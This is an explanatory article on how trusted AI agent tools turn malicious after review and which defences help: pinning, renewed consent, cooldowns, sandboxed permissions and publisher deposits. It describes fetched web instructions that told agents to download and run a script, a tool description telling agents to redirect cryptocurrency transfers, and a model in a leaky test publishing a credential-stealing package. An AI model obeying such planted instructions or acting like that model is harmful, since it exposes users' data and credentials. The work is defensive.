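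The purchase price could still deter attackers from buying tools that offer them little. If a strike reaches 30% of users before removal, as in the earlier example, an attacker who paid $0.10 per user breaks even when each victim is worth about $0.33, and one who paid $0.30 per user breaks even at $1. Each victim might be worth less than that if the tool is a colour picker with no access to private data, but almost certainly not if it is an email server or a skill that can read cloud passwords.

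## How a tool changes after it has been trusted

However an attacker gains a good reputation, the attack only works if the tool behaves differently in use than it did when checked. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Suppose a scanner clears a skill on Monday, and a user reads its listing and installs it on Tuesday. If an agent then runs the skill once every working day for a year, about 250 runs depend on those two checks, and the publisher may be able to change what the skill does before any of those runs.

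### Five ways a tool can change

The simplest way for a trusted tool to change is through an automatic update. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can install plugins, which are packages of skills and other add-ons. Trent (2026) notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that both programs update plugins automatically by default, so a publisher can send new code to users without their clicking anything.

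A skill can also tell the agent to read a web page, for example for instructions on installing a program the skill needs. Whoever controls the page can rewrite it while the skill's files, version number and scan results stay the same. Anthropic's documentation warns that skills which fetch outside pages are risky for this reason, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Many tools download other packages when they run, and those packages can change too. In January 2026 the security company SafeDep demonstrated this with a script that requested a package without specifying a version. As *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains, the package is harmless or does not yet exist when a reviewer reads the skill. The publisher later releases a malicious version of the package, which the user's computer downloads the next time the script runs. Even a perfect review would have missed this, because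 there was no malicious code at the time.

The operator of a remote MCP server can change it at any time without an update that users would see. Browser extensions that receive commands from a server have a similar weakness. For *Botnet in the Browser* (2017), researchers submitted test extensions of this kind to the Chrome and Mozilla stores and disconnected their server during the review, and both stores approved the extensions.

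Harmful code can also be in the tool from the start and stay inactive until a certain date or condition. The NuGet packages set to fail in 2027 and 2028 worked this way, and so did the code in flatmap-stream that ran only inside one Bitcoin wallet. Because the files never change, a careful reader could find the code before it runs.

### AIR's landing-page skill

In June 2026 the security company AIR reported an experiment with instructions that an agent fetches from the web. Its researchers wrote a skill named brand-landingpage for designing a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. For setup, the skill sent the agent to an address that resembled Google's but belonged to AIR. At first, the address led to the real Stitch documentation.

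AIR borrowed a reputation for the skill by submitting it to a collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars and 156 skills. The maintainers accepted it within a few days. GitHub counts stars for a whole repository, so the new skill appeared with all 36,000, although the people who gave them had never seen it. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

Every scanner that AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh, rated the skill safe. They examined its files, which were harmless. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

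Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that an honest author could have written the same text. A guide to a young product would naturally refer to the latest documentation and let the agent handle the installation. Only the address was wrong, and a user would have to know Google's real address to notice.

AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News notes that no one has independently confirmed this figure and that AIR was launching its own marketplace for skills. The same caution applies to AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. Hoppe checked other parts of the account on GitHub, where the submission, the maintainers' review and the skill file were public. The file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR's report.

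The method would work whether the true number was 26,000 or 2,600. About three weeks before AIR's report, Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh. Real attackers had also been keeping harmful instructions on outside websites for months.

### Plugin4Shell

One defence against later changes is pinning, which means accepting only one chosen version of a tool. Marketplaces for coding agents pin plugins by commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code. A reviewer approves a snapshot, the marketplace records its hash, and the agent should then run only that snapshot.

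On 17 September 2026 AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in this process that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report installing the pinned version. If plugins updated automatically, the attacker could replace one already on the user's machine.

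The attack required control of the plugin's repository. A patient attacker has that control from the start, and anyone who buys or steals a publisher's account gains it. A more careful review would not have helped, because the attacker could replace the code afterward.

The fix is a short check. After downloading the code, the agent checks which snapshot it has and stops if that differs from the pin. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* on 21 September that Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot about three months after AIR first reported the problem, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. The Anthropic and OpenAI fixes give this finding outside support, which the figure of 26,000 agents lacks.

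AIR argues that marketplaces could not have fully solved the problem themselves, because the agent fetches and installs the code on the user's machine. They could have blocked one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would have excluded other hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not have protected Gemini CLI.

### What each control covers

The table shows how four controls work against each route, assuming the software applies them correctly. Renewed consent means asking the user to approve a tool again when its description or permissions change. A cooldown blocks installation of a new release until it has been public for a set time.

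| Route | Pinning by content hash | Renewed consent | Review of differences between versions | Cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic update | Closed until the user accepts a new version | Closed only if the description or permissions change | Closed if the reviewer spots the harmful code | Closed if someone discovers the attack in time |
| Fetched instructions | Open | Open | Open | Open |
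| Changed dependency | Closed if the pin covers dependencies | Open | Closed if the review covers dependencies and spots the harmful code | Closed if the delay covers dependencies and someone discovers the attack in time |
| Remote server | Open | Closed only if the description or permissions change | Open | Open |
| Code that waits | Open | Open | Open if the code was in the first version | Open unless someone finds the code in time |

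A content hash is a stronger pin than a version number, because a publisher may be able to attach the same number to different files. To cover dependencies, the pin has to include a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the tool uses. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that this would take the author almost no effort and would block the attack route SafeDep demonstrated. A malicious author has no reason to provide a lockfile, though, so the registry or the user has to require one.

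Pinning would not have stopped AIR's skill, because its files never changed. A registry could require skills to include their setup instructions so that pinning covers them, but the agent would still have to refuse instructions from other pages. Pinning also keeps old security flaws in place. When users update, they must again rely on the publisher's record unless someone examines the code. A company may also leave some machines without pins. The security company Red Canary warns of this problem with browser extensions, and it has seen some customers with more than 3,000 different ones.

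Asking users to approve a tool again after it changes can work even when nobody outside the publisher's company can inspect the code. When a user approves an MCP server, the application can store a fingerprint of each function's name, description and inputs, and stop if the server later sends something different. Chrome similarly requires users to accept any new permissions an extension update needs, but developers can avoid asking again by requesting more permissions than they need at the start (Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos, 2020, *You've Changed*).

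An attacker may not need new permissions. iRecorder's malicious update required none, and a server that sends email can start copying messages to a stranger without changing its description. Asking users to consent again is more useful against an attacker who tries to turn a calculator into a tool that reads email. If the application asked about every reworded sentence in a tool's description, users would probably start approving changes without reading them.

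Reviewing the changes between two versions takes much less work than reading the whole tool, and it focuses on the update, where a patient attacker often adds malicious code. Pantelaios and colleagues automated part of this work using 922,684 versions of Chrome extensions collected from January 2014 to April 2020. They looked for extensions whose ratings had suddenly fallen, compared the complaints with the dates of updates, and identified 45 extensions that had turned malicious. They then recorded which browser functions the added code used and searched for similar additions in other extensions.

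This search uncovered 143 malicious extensions. In 2020, 64 of them were still in the store, with about 2.5 million users. The method starts from known attacks, so it might miss a new kind of attack. It also needs plenty of user feedback to find the first cases. Only 2,256 extensions had the 50 rated comments that the researchers required, and most ClawHub listings have no comments. WordPress.org's review of plugin releases doesn't depend on user feedback because it examines every update, and it caught a backdoor in July 2026.

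A reviewer has to compare the files that users receive in each version, because a release can contain code that is missing from the public source. This comparison will not reveal code that was in the tool from the beginning or instructions kept on another server.

### How long malicious releases last

A cooldown protects a user only if someone discovers the attack before the delay ends. The most extensive measurements of how long detection takes come from browser extensions. Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, studied 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. They call this a lower bound, since earlier versions may also have been malicious. But it could overstate the detection time for an extension that receives commands from a server, because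 the operator may have turned it malicious long after the last update.

Average ratings gave users almost no warning. Among rated extensions, the median score was 4.997 out of 5 for malicious ones and 5 for harmless ones. About 52% of the malicious extensions had no ratings. Pantelaios and colleagues got more information from ratings by looking for sudden drops, which an average can hide.

News of a malicious extension does not always reach other stores. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, February 2026) describes 11 malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, that stayed in Microsoft's Edge store for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions for malware. In December 2025 the researchers reported seven extensions that were still available and malicious, and Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day.

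Another approach is to look for extensions run by the same people. Attackers can change the code, web addresses and developer names that link their extensions, so *Time Is of the Essence* (Olsson, 2026) groups extensions by the timing of their updates instead. This could help a registry that has caught one of an attacker's extensions find the others.

Recent attacks on package registries were discovered much faster. In March 2026 npm removed the malicious versions of axios after about three hours, and in July defenders spotted both of the Paperclip attacker's PyPI packages in under two hours. Trent describes another PyPI case that Anthropic disclosed that month. During a cybersecurity test that was not properly isolated from the internet, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 published a package that stole credentials. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's defences removed it after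 roughly an hour.

But these are individual cases, and the public is more likely to hear about attacks that someone catches. One of the malicious NuGet packages caused failures for at least ten months before anyone reported it. Attacks may be discovered sooner in package registries than in extension stores on average, but a few quick discoveries are not enough to estimate the difference.

### A seven-day cooldown and three known attacks

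In July 2025 GitHub added cooldowns, which delay the adoption of new releases, to Dependabot, its service for updating dependencies. npm and several other package managers offer them too. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that malicious code often arrives in an ordinary new release and harms the projects that adopt it quickly. A delay gives scanners and other people time to find the attack first.

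By the end of April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 popular projects in one study had tried Dependabot's cooldown, a setting that delays updates to newly released versions. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the reason was known. Seven days was the most common choice, at 64.3% of the general delays. Another project misnamed the setting, so its cooldown had no effect.

The table applies a seven-day cooldown to three attacks described earlier.

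| Attack | Detection lag | Effect of a seven-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip look-alike packages on PyPI, July 2026 | Under two hours | Blocks both packages |
| Paperclip look-alike skills, July 2026 | 21 days | Delays the malicious version until 18 July, two weeks before its discovery |
| ShadyPanda's extensions, from mid-2024 | About 17 months | Delays the malicious update by one week, just over 1% of the lag |

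For the Paperclip skills, the result depends on when the waiting period starts. The first installs appeared on 5 July, so a rule based on the age of the listing would have allowed new installs from 12 July, the day after the skills turned malicious. The table assumes a stricter rule, in which every change restarts the waiting period. A skill's files can change without a new version number, so the software would have to detect such changes itself.

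A cooldown of a little over 21 days would have covered the Paperclip skills, but nobody could reasonably delay every update for 17 months to stop ShadyPanda. The group also needed only one update, because the new code then fetched instructions from a server every hour. Those instructions were not releases, so no cooldown would have delayed them.

A seven-day cooldown would have held back the malicious version of postmark-mcp, released on 17 September 2025, until 24 September, just one day before the public learned of the attack. Attackers can also delay the malicious behaviour. If the code does nothing for its first eight days, people who run the release during a seven-day cooldown will see nothing wrong, although a scanner might still recognise the code.

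Scanners can examine a release during a cooldown without any user installing it. Tenable's empty npm releases attracted about 135 downloads each, which suggests that automated systems routinely fetch new releases. This answers the objection that if everyone waited seven days, nobody would use a release during that week, and some attacks might simply come to light a week later. Most of the projects in Tanaka and colleagues' study had also never used Dependabot's cooldown, so universal waiting is a long way off.

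The reply is convincing for packages with recognisable malicious code, such as the Paperclip attacker's packages on PyPI, but much weaker for browser extensions. In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez (2024) found that antivirus engines detected only 1% of the extensions that Google had flagged as malware. Some attacks may also become visible only when people use the software. Freund found the xz backdoor because it slowed down his logins, which he could not have noticed without running the affected version.

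Scanning can be dangerous too if the scanner runs the code. One of the 15 systems that ran the package from Anthropic's test was a security company's scanner, and the credentials stolen from it gave access to other systems.

The main drawback of a cooldown is that it also delays security fixes. Attackers can learn where a flaw is from the published fix while some users are still waiting to install it. Tanaka and colleagues cite research from 2015 that linked outdated dependencies to greater security risk.

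Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how the risk of installing a malicious release compares with the risk of leaving a security flaw unfixed. Suppose one release in 5,000 is malicious and someone catches it within a week. Suppose also that one release in 20 fixes a security flaw, and that attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting the flaw on a given machine during a week's delay. For each release, waiting a week then removes a risk of 1 in 5,000 and adds a risk of 1 in 20,000, so it prevents four times as many attacks as it allows. If the chance of exploitation were 1 in 100, the added risk would be 1 in 2,000, and waiting would allow 2.5 times as many attacks as it prevents.

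Letting security fixes through immediately would reduce this drawback, but the publisher should not decide what counts as a fix. Jia Tan released the updated xz backdoor along with a supposed repair for memory errors. A safer rule would exempt a release only if it fixes an independently confirmed flaw, and would still require a review of all its other changes.

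## Limits that hold whatever the publisher's record

A cooldown or a code review protects users only if someone spots the malicious release in time. Another approach is to limit what the tool can take from each victim, which makes a long con less worthwhile. A calculator that cannot open files or reach the internet would give an attacker almost nothing, even with a million users. After the xz attack, the Bytecode Alliance argued for this kind of restriction in *The XZ Backdoor and Wasmtime*. The group develops Wasmtime, a program that runs other software in isolation.

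### Giving a tool only what it needs

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. Most agent tools have much more. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) explains that an MCP server on the user's machine typically runs with all the user's file permissions, and that approving a call to the server does not limit which files the server then opens. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counts over 90 functions in GitHub's official server, including one that deletes files. The paper adds that almost all applications enable new functions from a server without asking the user.

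*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate permissions for each kind of access. A server's publisher lists what the server needs, such as "read files" or "use the network", and the user narrows each item to a particular folder or web address. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that blocks all other access. The server receives environment variables, which are settings that often hold access keys, only if the user has approved them.

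The researchers used AI to generate permission lists for 296 popular MCP servers. Of these servers, 83.1% needed network access, 79.6% needed environment variables and 74.1% needed to read files. Refusing any of these permissions outright would break most servers, so the protection has to come from limiting what each permission covers.

To test this, Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that stole the user's private key for remote logins. Without restrictions, the server sent the key out. Blocking its network access stopped it from sending the key but not from reading it, while restricting its file access stopped it from reading the key. AgentBound also stopped a maps server that secretly switched from Google's address to another. AgentBound's container added less than half a second at startup and under a millisecond per operation. AgentBound could not stop a time server whose description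 told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the agent made those transfers through a different tool that had permission to make them.

Credentials need limits too. *MCP-38* (2026) gives the example of email summarisers that can also send and delete messages, and warns that servers gain permissions with new features but never lose them when those features are removed. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends access tokens that allow only specific actions and expire quickly. If a calendar tool's token can only read events and expires after an hour, a malicious update cannot use it to delete events or to read them a month later.

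When a tool needs dangerous powers to do its job, the user can approve individual actions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue for stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an external email or deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working scientific computing system that follows this pattern. By default, its coding agents can freely edit files in the user's project folders but must ask before writing elsewhere or submitting a computing job.

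The timing of the approval matters when the tool itself is malicious. Asking the user to approve an email to Ana would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the server added its hidden recipient after the agent called it. To reveal that recipient, the application or the mail service would have had to show the user the finished message, with every recipient, just before it went out.

### Data hidden in permitted requests

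A list of permitted destinations controls where a tool can send data, but not which data it sends there. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. In its example, a tool sends scanned documents to an outside service, ocr.example, which turns them into text. The service is allowed to see invoices but not salaries. A malicious version of the tool keeps a salary sheet from one call in memory and adds it to a later request that carries an invoice. Whoever runs the service now has the salaries, even though the publisher's signature is valid and the destination is on the list.

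Clearing the tool's memory between calls would stop this version of the attack. But sometimes a single call needs both documents, for example to compare them, and the tool can then copy one into the request for the other.

The researchers tested the attack against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits the files, programs and destinations a tool can use. Its strongest configuration blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted address, but the salary attack succeeded in all three trials under each of the defence's seven configurations. The researchers also used a language model to generate 91 other malicious variants. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that used a permitted destination.

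Their remedy, called germline execution, controls what data the code can see:

1. The company labels its data and decides which labels each destination may see. Here the salary sheet is HR data, the invoice is finance data, and ocr.example may see only finance data.
2. At installation, the system starts a clean process that loads the tool's code but never receives user data.
3. When the agent calls the tool, the system groups destinations and recipients by what they may see. It uses only the labels, not the contents of the documents.
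4. The system makes a fresh copy of the clean process for each group. The copy that serves ocr.example gets the invoice, but only the name of the salary sheet. The copy that returns a result to the agent gets both documents.
5. A separate program, the broker, handles all requests. It sends a request to ocr.example only if it comes from the copy that serves that destination. If the other copy tries to send something different, the broker blocks the request and records the mismatch.
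6. The system discards the copies. Anything the tool needs to remember goes into outside storage, where a later copy can read it only if everyone that copy serves may see it.

The malicious code still runs, but the copy that can reach ocr.example never had the salary sheet.

Aun and colleagues ran 51 attack cases three times each, for 153 runs, under this system and five alternatives. The alternatives include an ablation, which is their own system without the separate copies.

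| Protection | Runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Valid signature from a known publisher | 74.5% |
| Signature, plus sensitivity labels on the tool's output | 70.6% |
| Signature and labels, plus limits on files and destinations | 33.3% |
| All of these, plus a fresh process for each call | 9.8% |
| Ablation: one fresh copy per call, holding all the data | 5.9% |
| Germline execution | 0% |

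The researchers wrote these attacks themselves, so the percentages do not predict how often real attacks would succeed, but the order of the results is still informative. Limits on files and destinations stopped more than half of the leaks that got past a signature check, and most of the rest depended on data from earlier calls.

A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and a call that needed three copies took 97 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers ran without changes and gave the same answers as before in 780 calls, except for the current time reported by a clock function.

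Aun and colleagues also prove that a destination's requests cannot depend on data it may not see, whatever the tool's code does. The proof assumes that:

- copies can communicate only through the broker;
- the clean process really contains no user data;
- the operating system, the broker and the signature check work correctly;
- the company has labelled its data correctly;
- function names, document names and other routing details contain no secrets.

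An assistant that names a file "Ana Lopez redundancy letter" would break the last of these, because every destination may see the name.

The guarantee covers only disclosure. A tool could still leak information through the timing of its requests, or send a harmful command that contains no secret data, such as one to delete a database. The system also cannot copy a server that runs on the publisher's own computer, so it can only assume that any reply might contain everything the server was ever allowed to see. If a company treats its mail service as a single destination, a tool could add a hidden recipient without breaking the rule, because the mail service is already allowed to see the message. Email tools therefore need a check on the final list of recipients.

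### Deposits that a publisher can lose

AgentValve limits how much money a buyer can lose to a seller, but a deposit puts the publisher's own money at risk. A deposit is enough by itself to make a strike unprofitable if

deposit × share forfeited × chance that someone proves the harm > expected gain from the strike

The $15,000 strike in the earlier example, which reached 30% of 10,000 users, called for a deposit of more than $30,000 if the chance of proof was 50%. If the registry requires tighter permissions, so that each victim is worth only 10 cents, the strike earns 0.3 × 10,000 × $0.10 = $300, and a deposit of just over $600 is enough. Deposits are therefore most practical for tools that can do little harm.

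The deposit must be much larger if only part of it is taken. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, assumes an 80.5% chance of detection and forfeiture of about a third of the deposit. Under those assumptions, the deposit must be about 3.8 times the attacker's gain.

SkillBond has one of the more detailed designs for agent skills, but it runs on a test network, where no real money is at stake. It sets minimum deposits of $25, $500 and $10,000 for its three levels of trust. A publisher loses the deposit only if the skill contains known malicious code or does something outside its declared permissions. The accuser must supply a signed monitoring report or steps that others can repeat. A committee decides each case, and the publisher can appeal.

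This is a sensible standard of proof because it excludes ordinary mistakes by a language model. But it would be hard to meet if the harmful code ran once and then deleted itself, or ran on the publisher's server. Proof may also come too late. SkillBond lets publishers withdraw their deposits after seven days' notice, while the Paperclip skills went undetected for 21 days and ShadyPanda's extensions for about 17 months. An attacker could attack, ask for the deposit back and collect it before anyone noticed. Agents would see the pending withdrawal, but they couldn't tell from that alone that the publisher was an attacker, because honest publishers also withdraw their deposits.

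To discourage false accusations, SkillBond requires an accuser to deposit half as much as the publisher did, and keeps this money if the committee rejects the accusation. A successful accuser gets 80% of the publisher's deposit. If the publisher has deposited $1,000, an accuser stands to gain $800 or lose $500, so a false accusation is profitable on average if the chance of fooling the committee is above 38%. The rule also deters honest victims. Someone who lost a password to a skill with a $10,000 deposit would need $5,000 to report it. An attacker who expected to be caught could report the skill first from a second account and recover most of the deposit.

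Small publishers can ask sponsors to contribute to the deposit, so a volunteer with $25 could reach the $500 level with $475 from sponsors. Sponsors share any loss, which gives them a reason to check the publisher. But they would probably rely on the same track record as everyone else, and a patient attacker who persuaded them would risk only $25. SkillBond's developers acknowledge that an attacker with enough money could treat a lost deposit as a business expense.

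Other schemes are at an even earlier stage. PolicyLayer, which sells access controls for MCP servers, describes a bond from HiveTrust. In its first phase, HiveTrust charges a $0.25 fee and only records the amount a user claims to have deposited. *Economic Accountability Layer for AI Agent Tool-Use Protocol Governance* (Carroll, 2026) proposes deposits from the operators of MCP servers, but it is a design published to stop others from patenting the idea. None of these schemes has yet produced evidence that a deposit would deter a real attack.

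### Trust that expires

Mozilla's cargo-vet, a program for checking Rust packages, lets a project record that it trusts a publisher's releases of a package. Each record must have an end date, so that someone reconsiders the decision. *Trusting Publishers* calls such records "fundamentally a heuristic", because the publisher may not have written or reviewed all the code. *Wildcard Audit Entries* describes a similar record, in which someone vouches for every release from one account. These records last at most a year, but a single command renews all those that have expired or soon will.

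Wasmtime's maintainers used that command in August 2025. In *Update expired audits*, kasferdowsi (2025) pointed out that many of their records had expired on 30 July. By 21 August the expired records were making the project's automated tests fail. A maintainer, alexcrichton (2025), submitted the renewals in *Renew expiring cargo vet audits*, and a colleague responded within about a minute. Many of the records covered the project's own packages, so a quick approval was reasonable. But the same routine would extend trust in a stranger's package without anyone looking at the code. A registry could avoid this by requiring reviewers to describe what has changed since the last review before they renew a record.

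Review also takes time that maintainers may not have. Wasmtime's *Coding guidelines* let maintainers skip it for packages with at least 10,000 downloads a day. The reasoning is that other people would probably discover an attack on such a popular package quickly, and that Wasmtime takes at least two weeks to release any change. Two weeks would have been long enough for the axios attack, whose malicious versions lasted three hours, but not for the xz Utils backdoor, which lasted 33 days.

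This is a defensible choice for one project with limited time, but a registry should do the opposite and review popular tools more closely. Everyone else expects its reviewers, among others, to find the attack, and a popular tool exposes the most users. Closer review of popular tools would also make fake downloads less useful to a publisher, since adding 20,000 of them would attract more inspection. Attackers could still inflate other people's counts to waste reviewers' time, so the registry would need reasonably accurate download counts.

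### One policy for three tools

Suppose a registry lists a new weather tool, a popular email tool and a long-established credential manager, which stores passwords and fills them in for the agent. The table uses made-up figures for users and for what an attacker could gain from each one. The chances that a publisher is malicious come from the earlier example of 1,000 publishers.

| | New weather tool | Popular email tool | Credential manager |
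|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Gain per victim | $0.05 | $5 | $100 |
| Total at stake | $10 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Chance that the publisher is malicious | 3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Amount at stake × chance | $0.30 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Permitted destinations | One weather service | The user's mail service | Its own backup service |
| Files and credentials | None | One mail token | One encrypted password file |
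| Actions that need approval | None | Sending to a new recipient, deleting mail | Using a password on a new site |
| Check on each update | Automated scan | Scan, and one person reads the changes | Scan, and two people read the changes |
| Full re-review | When its permissions or owner change | Every year | Every six months |

The established publishers are one-sixth as likely to be malicious, but their tools put 50,000 and 200,000 times as much at stake. Reviewers should therefore check the credential manager's update first, then the email tool's, then the weather tool's. The publisher's record affects the order mainly when two tools have similar reach and access. If two email tools each have 100,000 users, it makes sense to start with the one from the newer publisher.

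Reputation can also decide the default ranking. The weather tool could start below older weather tools that work equally well and rise as it gains real users. The email tool and the credential manager could stay near the top of their categories, which would benefit their users, since most established publishers are honest.

But a publisher's good record should not exempt any of these tools from checks or earn them wider permissions. If the email tool's publisher wants it to read local files, the registry should review that request as carefully as it would a newcomer's, and users should have to approve it. The weather tool needs no access to files, even after ten clean years. A deposit of a few dollars might be reasonable for the weather tool, but a deposit large enough to cover the harm the credential manager could cause would exclude almost every publisher, so the registry has to rely on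 review for that tool.

Permissions also protect the credential manager's users least, because the tool needs every password to do its job and has to send encrypted copies to the backup service. A malicious update could weaken the encryption or hide a readable password in the backup, and neither a list of destinations nor a data label would reveal either. This is why two people read its changes in the example.

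The registry can require publishers to declare permissions and can hold back updates, but the application on the user's machine has to enforce the limits. If a tool runs on the publisher's server, the application can control only what it sends there.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Users often grant broad access anyway. In Claude Code, they approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, but in a test by Anthropic, as described by Hyrax, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

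Too many prompts can also lead people to switch the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. Some users had chosen it to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Checks can frustrate experts too. Wasmtime's Crichton (2024) complained that cargo-vet was becoming "a black box" and that work sometimes did not get done because of it. A registry with strict rules could likewise lose publishers and users to a laxer one.

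These are good reasons to rely less on prompts, but they do not weaken the case for limits that work without them. A weather tool that can reach only one service can run without prompting the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside an isolated environment cut prompts by 84%.

Someone still has to set those limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolation safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. AI can do part of this work. Bühler and colleagues used it to generate permissions for 48 servers, and these matched a human's choices 96.5% of the time. But 20 of the servers had at least one error, usually a missing permission. A missing permission could stop a tool from working and tempt its user to remove the limits altogether.

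Automated reviewers can replace some prompts too. In the test Hyrax describes, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. But a reviewer that sees only the agent's request to send an email would miss a recipient the tool adds afterwards.

Where an approval prompt is still necessary, the application can show it less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mentions Conleash, a system that reuses an earlier approval only for the same tool and within set limits on its inputs. Similarly, an email application could ask for approval only when a message is going to an address the user has never written to. If the application checked the finished message, this rule would have flagged postmark-mcp's hidden recipient the first time the server added it.
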